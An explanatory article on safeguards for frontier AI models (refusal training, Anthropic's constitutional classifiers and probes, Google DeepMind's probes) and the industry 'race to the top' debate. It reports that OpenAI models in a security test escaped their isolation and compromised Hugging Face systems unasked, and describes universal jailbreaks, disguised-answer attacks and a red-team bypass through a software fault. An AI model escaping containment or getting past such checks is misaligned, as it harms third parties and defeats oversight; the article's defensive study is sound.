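# Technical safeguards for advanced AI models and whether they raise safety across the industry

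## What safeguards are and what it means to raise an industry's standard

Companies that build advanced AI models also build safeguards, which are technical measures in or around a model meant to stop it from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Users encounter one when a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, but they don't see most of the others.

The harms at issue are severe ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the leading developers' industry body (which prefers the word "mitigation"), covers three kinds: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with advanced cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomous behaviour by the model itself. Misuse by people gets most of the attention. The worry is that a capable model gives a novice some of what used to take years of training, and there is some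 evidence for it. In research for the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for a virology procedure. Those who had a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet. (A feasible protocol is still a long way from a weapon.)

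Harm can also come from the model itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during internal security tests, the company's models got around the controls isolating them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute treats this kind of loss of control as a separate problem from misuse, which is the main subject of the dispute over industry standards.

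### One harmful request, from user to answer

Suppose someone with no laboratory training asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus. The developer's first chance to stop the model from helping is when it chooses the training data. If it leaves out the most dangerous virology, the model can offer little help however the user phrases the request, although a user who finds the missing knowledge elsewhere can paste it into the conversation. Access rules then determine who can use the model. The developer can open it to anyone with an email address, or it can use graded access, which gives verified users, such as a vaccine laboratory, more capability or fewer blocks than anonymous users.

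A classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks harmful inputs or outputs, may catch a user's message before the main model processes it. If the message gets through, the main model may still refuse it because of refusal training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A probe may be running at the same time. This is a small detector that takes little compute and monitors the model's internal activity instead of its text. If the model starts to answer, an output classifier can cut the answer off before the user sees it.

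Developers can also act on a user's account after a conversation ends. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review some of it. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, if reviewers find a serious enough offence, the company may disable the account, ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

These points differ in how easily someone can undo the safeguards applied there. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper about the misuse of alignment methods, rates changes to the training data as very demanding in computing power and expertise because the model must be retrained from scratch. Changes to the checks that run while the model is in use require far less of both. The developer faces the same difference when fixing its own safeguards. It can update a classifier without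 changing the model, but a mistake in the training data stays until the next model.

Developers stack these obstacles because none of them is reliable alone. This approach, called defence in depth, is meant to keep one failure from letting harm through. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at their 2023 AI summit, compares it to combining vaccines, masks and hand-washing. Each lets some infections through, but the combination lets through far fewer. The comparison holds only to the extent that the safeguards fail for different reasons. If the same disguise fools both the input and output classifiers, the second classifier adds no protection against it.

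Each added layer of safeguards also creates another chance for a false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard wrongly blocks. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about the weaknesses of national plans against biological attack, which might come from a public-health official or a terrorist. If a classifier blocks the official, that is a false positive.

### Hosted models, open-weight models and jailbreaks

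The path above applies to a hosted model, which users can reach only through the servers of its developer or a cloud provider. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights), run them and alter them. Most of the obstacles then apply only if whoever runs the copy chooses to use them.

| Where the developer can stop the request | What remains once the weights are public |
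|---|---|
| Training data | The gap in knowledge, unless someone fills it with further training or supplies the material |
| Access rules | Nothing after the download |
| Input and output classifiers | Only what the person running the model chooses to keep |
| Refusal training | A weak obstacle, which basic techniques remove cheaply |
| Probes | Only what the person running the model chooses to keep |
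| Account monitoring | Nothing, since there is no account with the developer |

The developer also cannot take the weights back or make anyone install a repaired version. A few developers offer a middle option between open and closed release, letting customers retrain a hosted model through an online interface, but the UK AI Security Institute warns that this can create weaknesses of its own. Open weights also have advantages. Researchers and firms that could not afford to train such a model can study and adapt one, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data to anyone. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models in capability.

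Hosted models have a different weakness, the jailbreak, which is any technique that gets a model to answer requests its safeguards should stop. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a field, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than one that works on a single request, because a weapons project involves many questions. Developers look for both kinds by red-teaming, in which people or programs test a model by acting as attackers. The UK AI Security Institute has red-teamed the leading companies' models and found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, though some took far more work than others. When a red team finds nothing, that is only limited evidence of safety, because the result depends, as Bengio and colleagues note, on who is on the team, what access they have and how many attempts they make.

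Most large developers decide how much protection a model gets through a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual procedure. The developer first tests whether the model has crossed a threshold, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some developers present this judgement as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough to deploy in a stated setting. OpenAI's framework, for example, has had two levels: "High", which requires safeguards and security controls, and "Critical", which requires a halt to further development until specified safeguards are in place. Developers set their own thresholds and can change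 them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was revising its thresholds in August 2026 as its models reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and had paused its largest planned training run of one kind in the meantime.

### How the field got here

Early safeguards relied largely on training. People rated a model's answers, and the developer trained the model towards the answers they preferred, including refusals. Companies then began making commitments to governments. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, which included red-teaming their models for biological and cyber dangers and sharing information about attempts to get round safeguards. In May 2024, at a summit in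 Seoul, 16 companies from several countries went further. According to the UK government, each agreed to publish a safety framework, say which risks it would consider intolerable and, in the most extreme case, not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. Seventeen Chinese companies made their own pledges that December. All these commitments were voluntary, and until 2025 the thresholds in the frameworks were mostly hypothetical. Bengio and colleagues record that several developers then found they could not rule out that a new model would meaningfully help a novice develop biological weapons, and released those models with extra safeguards, so the decision to release depended on the safeguards working. By November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was describing layers of safeguards that begin inside the company, with sealed-off environments during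 research and close monitoring of the model's behaviour while only the company is using it.

### Three meanings of a higher standard

The level of protection varies within an industry. The UK AI Security Institute found that some very recent models could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others withstood attacks by specialists for many hours. The difference depended mainly on how much effort the company had put into its defences, and more capable models were not noticeably better protected. So "raising the standard" could mean improving the best-protected model, the average, or the least protected model, and these improvements do not always happen together.

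Suppose four hypothetical firms each have a model with a protection score from 0 (it helps anyone with anything) to 100 (nobody gets harmful help from it). In one possible future, the three firms that already care about safeguards invest heavily in them. In another, those three firms' scores stay the same and only the fourth, firm D, improves.

| | At the start | A, B and C invest | Only D improves |
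|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firm A | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Firm B | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Firm C | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Firm D | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Best protected | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Average | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| Least protected | 10 | 10 | 30 |

In the middle column, the best score is up by half and the average is up by 15 points. But an attacker willing to try all four models is no worse off, because he ends up using firm D's. The last column is much worse for him, even though its average is lower than the middle column's.

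Scores above the lowest also matter, because many people who might do harm will not shop around; they will use the product already on their phone. If firm A has 70% of all users, B 20%, C 8% and D 2%, the score that a typical user faces goes from about 55 to 81 in the middle column. If D's model is too weak to help with a weapon, its score of 10 does little harm for now, and the public's protection depends on the safeguards on models that could help with one. But the cost of building a model of any given ability has fallen quickly, so D, or some firm not yet on the list, will eventually have such a model. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can still provide an adaptation buffer, the time between a dangerous capability first appearing and its becoming cheap and widely available to attackers. On this reasoning, a high score at the top is worth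 having even if the lowest score never rises, provided somebody uses the time to adapt.

The table leaves out two complications. First, a single firm has many scores. The UK AI Security Institute found the same model much harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other kinds, so an industry could improve a great deal on biology and hardly at all on cyberattacks. Second, if firm D publishes the weights of its model that scored 10, copies will stay in circulation. D's next model may score 50, but the lowest score among available models will not rise.

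People who want the industry to be safer disagree about which of these scores to work on, and how. Some favour a race to the top, in which one firm's good safety practice puts pressure on its rivals to match it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that his company had held back its first model for roughly six months and had been the first to adopt what it calls a responsible scaling policy, its version of a frontier safety framework. Others want to build protection into the model itself, so that it has some chance of still working after the model is downloaded; O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data with that aim. A third group thinks that firm D will improve only when it has to, and looks to law and shared standards. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count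 three serious proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. A fourth group thinks that misuse will move to whatever is unprotected. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes this case for cyberattacks, and people who accept it would rather work on defences outside the model, such as repairing software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Much of the disagreement is about facts: how long safeguards hold against a skilled attacker, how much they burden honest users and the firms that run them, and whether other developers adopt a safeguard that works at one, including those that would prefer not to pay for it.

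## The view that leading developers can pull the rest up

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued at length for the race to the top, most recently in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that refusing to build advanced AI would give up its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's answer was to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

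Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the race to the top means showing by example that responsible practice is possible, and "using market-like forces" to bring it about at other companies. He rejected the idea, which people sometimes take from the phrase, that Anthropic wants to get there first. On his account, the plan succeeds only if other firms' safeguards improve, whereas a plan to get there first could be judged by Anthropic's own models alone. Amodei also sets a stricter test, that the overall risk from AI should be lower than if Anthropic did not exist.

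The argument has some force because it doesn't rely on anyone's goodwill. Amodei accepts the usual worry that competition causes a race to the bottom on safeguards, since a firm that spends an extra month on them can lose customers to one that doesn't. But if customers, staff or reporters come to prefer the careful firm, the same competition puts its rivals at a disadvantage until they match it. This can happen without new laws, and even if the rivals don't share Anthropic's fears. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because it works through many scattered decisions.

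### How one firm's practice would reach another

When a developer runs strict safeguards on a popular model and keeps growing, it becomes harder for competitors that have never tried them to claim that such safeguards would ruin their products. Amodei's example is Anthropic's biological safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he says they are strict enough that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this in selling against Anthropic. Anthropic has therefore shown that a firm can prosper with strict blocks on biology, though it may lose some customers because of them. If such demonstrations worked, rivals would soon tighten their own blocks and stop advertising the looser ones, and the cheapest safeguards would probably spread first.

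Publishing the method makes it even cheaper for other developers to adopt, because they can skip the research. They still have to build the classifier, pay to run it on every conversation and deal with the customers it wrongly blocks. Such copying would be fairly easy to detect, because rivals' technical reports would describe the method and firms too small to have invented it would use it.

Some of what a safeguards team learns is too useful to attackers to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives its members a way to share such findings privately. The Forum issues reports on common practice, and in March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. If they do, a jailbreak that one member discovers should stop working on other members' models before it becomes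 public, and keep working for longer on models from firms outside the Forum. Outsiders can rarely see whether this happens, although a body that red-teams many companies' models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could check by trying the same jailbreak on all of them over several weeks. The Forum does nothing about a firm that stays out and ignores its reports. Competitors are also limited in what they may agree among themselves. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination on the pace of development are legally difficult and would need government support.

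Amodei's most vivid example of this influence is recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own recollection. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have to show they fit its culture, so they will cite its safety practices whatever their real reasons, and other companies may overestimate how much recruits care. An overestimate would still improve safeguards for a while. Better evidence would be firms with weak safeguards losing people they wanted to keep, then strengthening them in response.

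Customers probably have less influence. A bank that buys a chatbot will pay to keep its own data from leaking, but it has little reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from building a weapon. Customer demand can even weaken safeguards. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until the summer of 2026, gives an example in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). Anthropic had decided to stop offering "zero data retention", an arrangement in which a company keeps no record of what its customers send, which makes misuse harder to spot. It then reversed course, and Zarkesh counts the original decision among the safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure. Customer demand would raise safety only if large buyers asked suppliers about protection against serious misuse and switched when the answers were poor.

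The remaining way for leading developers to raise standards is by influencing legislation, which can reach firms that are unwilling to follow them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the current version of Anthropic's scaling policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he hoped governments would treat voluntary practice as a "floor" for regulation if there was the political will, and that otherwise voluntary practice might be the best anyone could get. One would expect new laws to require what leading firms already do, and there are signs of this. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI, that company frameworks became a foundation for safety laws in California, New York and the European Union.

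Similar practice at several firms doesn't show who caused it. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones. But as Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics*, pressure from regulators on all the firms at once could also explain the resemblance. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. The timing of each change and the reasons people gave for it are better evidence of the cause than the resemblance is.

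Anthropic's scaling policy also applies the idea to Anthropic. Version 3.0, from February 2026, commits the company to a serious effort to match any rival whose safeguards are more effective, if it can do so at comparable cost. That condition suggests that a leader's example is less likely to spread expensive safeguards than cheap ones, which almost any firm can afford to copy. Anthropic has itself stepped back from acting alone on one expensive safeguard, protecting model weights against theft by governments. It previously described this as its own commitment, but version 3.0 presents it as a recommendation for the whole industry.

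### The 2026 release pause

A fair test of whether Anthropic means what it says is therefore how it behaves when a safeguard is expensive. In the November essay, Amodei disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Some launches were delayed, and Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Several news reports conflated the release pause with another decision in the essay, to delay the main training run of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks.

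Anthropic gave up whatever it would have earned from the delayed launches, and some of its lead. Amodei argued that a six-week training delay is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had also delayed a wider release earlier in the year. It had the first models of its Mythos class in February, but until June it let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them while it built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so such leads do run out quickly. The company also diverted dozens of technical staff to safety and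 security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence of investor approval, since it covers one morning's trading in a stock less than two weeks old. If investors did approve of the delay, defenders of the strategy can argue that rivals will see caution rewarded, but they can less easily cite the delay as proof of sincerity, because the company gave up less than it seemed to. Anthropic also had its reputation to consider. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

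Some critics doubt how much the delays achieve. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction. But in the group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, largely because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimate doesn't cover the release pause, which has the more modest purpose of keeping a capable model from the public until the classifiers are good enough, and can achieve that however fast research moves.

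### Objections and replies

Ben Thompson, a business analyst, argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety lets it favour its business aggressively. The broader worry is that firms profit from being seen as safe. Someone who accepts Amodei's theory can reply that they are supposed to, since rivals won't copy a practice that earns nothing. That reply holds as long as a firm's reputation reflects its practice. But customers can't tell how many harmful requests a classifier misses, so a firm with good publicity and mediocre safeguards may do as well as one with better safeguards. Outside inspection would bring reputation closer to practice. Anthropic now gives evaluators from several organisations, including the nonprofit METR, access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed the company to this in the September essay, where he also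 called on governments to make other frontier companies match it.

Rival executives instead suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its competitors. The Information, an American technology publication, reported that the heads of Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta had all criticised Amodei directly or indirectly. According to the translation by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), one complaint was that he exaggerates the dangers of open models, which compete with Anthropic's own. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse the company of regulatory capture, meaning bending regulation to its own advantage. In its defence, he says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's safety law than the one that passed.

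Other critics complain that Anthropic's proposals are too weak. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of nine charges against the company that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published in October. One is that a draft bill the company shared with Congress would have made it very hard for the government to block any developer's system, including Anthropic's. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. Zarkesh explains both complaints by saying that every lab's preferences about regulation will follow its competitive interests to some degree, and that even Anthropic may struggle to separate those interests from its arguments about safety.

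The objection that a firm at the frontier speeds up the race is harder to answer, and Amodei largely accepts it. He writes that the race to the top works better for a leader, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has accelerated the field a great deal, partly by pressing OpenAI and Google to focus on using AI to build better AI. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown on 5 June 2026 and four days later released a model that topped every major benchmark, though with safeguards that blocked high-risk requests. Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, and that a firm's example has much more influence when it leads.

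Mowshowitz isn't persuaded, because he thinks Anthropic's strategy induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice. He considers that a bad trade if even the best practice falls far short of what is needed. He adds that a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei says in a footnote that this is true to some extent, which is hard to reconcile with a remark on Calvin's list that "you can't do safety from second place". Events in 2026 partly support Mowshowitz. OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind by August, well before Anthropic announced its own delay. It later published closely guarded measurements of how well its models predict text, with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch. OpenAI is not a straggler, however, so neither case shows that a firm far behind could set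 an example.

Some opponents of the strategy accept that it has had an effect. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. The remaining dispute is whether those improvements are worth the faster AI development, and nobody has a good way to compare the two. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, which one company's example could not bring about. Better classifiers at three or four companies would matter much more to someone mainly worried about misuse of the next few models.

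Finally, a company can drop what it adopted voluntarily. Anthropic's scaling policy used to commit it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 removed this commitment, on the grounds that a company pausing alone would fall behind and lose its influence over safety. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic now has a lower starting level of protection and will adopt stronger measures only if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. If every company took this position, none would be the first to adopt a burdensome safeguard unless it had a clear lead, and there may be no such company. Readers who had taken the old policy as a promise were angry. One argued in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

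Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. The old policy also had an escape clause, and it discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive requirements. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that the company wouldn't keep, and they note that existing protections stayed in place. They still fear that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Firms that copied Anthropic's earlier framework can copy the weaker version too. The release pause came about nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so its policy no longer required the pause, and the company chose it at a time when it could afford to.

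## How layered protection of a hosted model works

The misuse classifiers that Anthropic found inadequate in November 2026 are one of several layers of protection around a hosted model. Leading developers cite these layers as proof that a company can sell a powerful model to the public and still stop most serious misuse. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published extensively on how their layers work and what they cost to run, which rivals would want to know before copying them.

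### Teaching the model to refuse

Refusal training is the oldest layer. In its simplest form, the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with useful answers, then adjusts the model's weights until it tends to give the right kind of response to each. The model learns a pattern from these examples, but they don't state the rule behind it. So it may refuse a pharmacist who mentions a lethal dose, and help someone whose dangerous request doesn't resemble anything in the training set.

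Deliberative alignment, a method from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, tries to teach the rule too. It is meant for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the procedure. The developer gives a capable reasoning model a request and the part of a written safety policy that applies to it. The model works through the policy in writing and then answers. The developer then removes the policy and trains a model on the request, reasoning and answer. After enough examples, that model can reason from the policy without having it in the prompt. Guan and colleagues trained a model on its own reasoning, while several later projects have used a strong model to teach a weaker one. Larger teachers tend to produce safer examples.

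The training material is fairly easy to make. *STAR-1* (2025) sorts harmful requests into eight categories. A request for an email that tricks people into giving up their bank details, for instance, falls under privacy. Each category has a policy, based on the usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, that states its objective and how the model should handle such requests. A reasoning model wrote out its thinking and an answer for about 41,000 combinations of request and policy. The final training set has only about a thousand examples, few enough for a small firm to afford.

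Developers don't rely on safety training alone. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested one of Anthropic's Claude models on jailbreak attempts that were new to its safeguards. The model refused 14% of them on its training alone and over 95% when separate classifiers protected it. Training alone would have led it to refuse a much larger share of harmful requests that didn't use a jailbreak. These results date from January 2025, and a newer model trained to reason about a policy, a method called deliberative alignment, would probably do better. But in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) still considered current training techniques too fragile to be sufficient. Deliberative alignment also leaves some unsafe behaviour in place, which *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* attributes to the model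 as it was before safety training.

A model is hard to protect partly because the same network has to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Customers want it to follow unusual instructions, but that flexibility gives attackers more ways to phrase a request. Retraining the model to fix a weakness can also change how it answers everyone else. A separate classifier only has to judge whether text is harmful.

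### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's system of separate classifiers is named after its "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow and block. The version for chemical weapons blocks content such as how to acquire, purify and scale up the production of restricted chemicals, and allows content such as lists of common medications and explanations of high-school chemistry. The allowed categories are meant to limit false positives, since without them a classifier could learn to flag chemistry in general.

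Training a classifier requires examples, so Anthropic generates them from its list of rules, the constitution. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse, to write requests covering every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers then made more examples by translating and rewording the existing ones, applying known jailbreaks, and having the helpful-only model invent new attacks. They also added a large pool of harmless text, which they got from contractors because they chose not to use customers' conversations.

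The researchers used all this to train two classifiers, both of them language models. The input classifier checks the user's message and can block it before the main model answers. The output classifier checks the answer, which is harder because chatbots show their answers as they write them. If the classifier waited for the complete answer, the user would already have read it, unless the company held back every answer until the check was over and left honest users waiting at a blank screen.

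The output classifier makes a new prediction at every token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. It estimates from the text so far how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. In training, every partial answer carries the label of the complete one, so the classifier learns to recognize early signs of a harmful answer. Suppose a model starts to explain how to produce a toxin. The score might be 0.05 during a paragraph of history, 0.4 when the answer turns to production, and 0.9 at the first specific quantity. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would cut off the answer at that quantity, after the user had seen the history. The company can't take back text that is already on the screen, so if the classifier reacts two sentences late, the user will have seen two sentences that should have been blocked.

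The software that acts on the classifier's decision also has to work. During red-teaming of an early version, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Apart from this case, nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attempts.

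The design is easy to update. If a new kind of weapon becomes a concern, Anthropic can add it to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. However, the 2025 system increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and blocked some harmless requests. A company with thin margins could reasonably have declined to copy the system because of the added expense.

### Judging the answer together with the question

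In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues presented Anthropic's replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They had found that the earlier output classifier couldn't judge some answers because it saw them without the question. "Yes, about twice that much" could be advice about flour or about a nerve agent. Attackers had found ways to get answers that looked harmless by themselves but were harmful to anyone who knew the question. These disguises also made the model perform worse. Under two such attacks, Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% and 32%. But the drop differed so much between the two attacks that a better disguise might reduce performance very little.

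The solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the user's message, then judges the answer in the context of that message, a batch of tokens at a time. Red-teamers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as with the old pair of classifiers. But a larger model now had to process every answer, and the safeguard needed 50% more computing power.

Nearly all of that effort goes on conversations about recipes, homework and code. Anthropic therefore added a smaller classifier to screen every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a false alarm from the small classifier leads to a second check, which the user usually doesn't notice. Missing a harmful exchange is much worse, because it never reaches the larger classifier. So the developer sets the small classifier's threshold low and accepts many false alarms.

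How much a cascade saves depends on the price of the first stage and the share of traffic that goes on to the second:

$$\text{cost per conversation} = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

Here $c_1$ is the cost of the cheap check, $c_2$ the cost of the thorough one, and $f$ the fraction of traffic that gets both. Suppose a company handles a million conversations a day and the thorough check costs one cent per conversation. Running it on everything costs $10,000 a day. If a classifier at a third of the price screens all the traffic and sends 5% on to the thorough check, the first stage costs $3,333 and the second $500, for a total of $3,833. This saves 62%, and the first stage accounts for 87% of the remaining cost. Making the first stage almost free would save more than $3,000 a day, while sending on 1% of the traffic instead of 5% would save only $400.

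Cunningham and colleagues ran into the same limit. In their first cascade, a small classifier about a third the size of the larger one passed on roughly 10% of traffic to it, and the small classifier accounted for about 77% of the total computation. The cascade still used 5.4 times less computing power than the exchange classifier alone, although much of that reduction came from a newer model and better engineering in the second stage. To reduce computation much further, they needed a first stage that used almost no computing power.

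### Linear probes

A language model turns each token into long lists of numbers, called activations, as the token passes through the model's layers. These numbers carry information about what the text means, and the model has to compute them anyway. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

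In this formula, $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$. Training finds the list of weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives a 50% probability that the exchange is harmful, a total of 3 gives about 95%, and a total of −3 gives about 5%. The probe is called "linear" because its only operation on the activations is a weighted sum.

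To show how little compute a probe needs, Cunningham and colleagues did the calculation for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A probe that uses every layer of the model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

The probe must score every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one then turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens at which the probe was most confident of harm. This lets the probe rate a harmless opening as harmless and change its rating later. It also penalises confident false alarms heavily,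 which matters because a single flag can cut off the rest of an answer.

They also averaged the score over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a flag. Each change improved the probe, and using both worked best. On a collection of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe performed nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which matters less in a first stage than in a final one.

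Anthropic's production system uses the probe to screen every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, the larger classifier also examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores before converting them to probabilities, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight and the classifier's 45%. Anthropic ran this system in the background for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system would have refused about one request in 2,000.

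| System | How it checks | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---:|
| 2025 design | One classifier for inputs, another for outputs | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier judges the answer with the question in view | 150 |
| First cascade | A small classifier screens everything and sends on about 10% | 27.8 |
| Production system | A probe screens everything and sends on about 5.5% | 3.5 |

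Anthropic reports a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four designs. Compared with the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the 2025 design added roughly 24% to the compute needed to run a model, the new system would add a little under 1%, although this is only a rough estimate because the two papers' set-ups differ. Screening alone would account for a factor of about 18 in the 40-fold reduction, since the larger classifier handles one exchange in 18. The rest presumably comes from the second-stage classifier, which uses less compute than the exchange classifier.

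With computing costs that low, a developer can no longer cite them as a reason for not having classifiers, though other obstacles remain. For example, a firm that copies the method still has to train its own probe for each new model, because activations mean different things in different models.

### Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini around the same time and tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues chose this field partly because harmful requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones. A security engineer testing her own company's network asks much the same questions as an attacker, and their questions resemble the ordinary programming requests that make up a large share of traffic.

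The researchers' main difficulty was input length. Training on very long inputs raised the cost more than tenfold, so they wanted probes that could learn from short inputs and still work on long ones. Existing designs did this badly. Suppose, for example, that a probe averages its token scores and flags any input with an average above zero. It gives 20 suspicious tokens a score of 5 each and every other token a score of −1. In a 40-token message, the average is 2, so the probe flags it. If the same 20 tokens appear in a 10,000-token document, the average is about −0.99, so the probe doesn't flag it.

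One new probe design, MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so harmless text can't dilute the signal. The version the researchers chose averages scores over ten-token windows and uses the highest average. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that automatically writes and improves programs, and it found a probe design that outperformed the baselines. Besides new designs, the probes needed varied training data to handle the range of real traffic.

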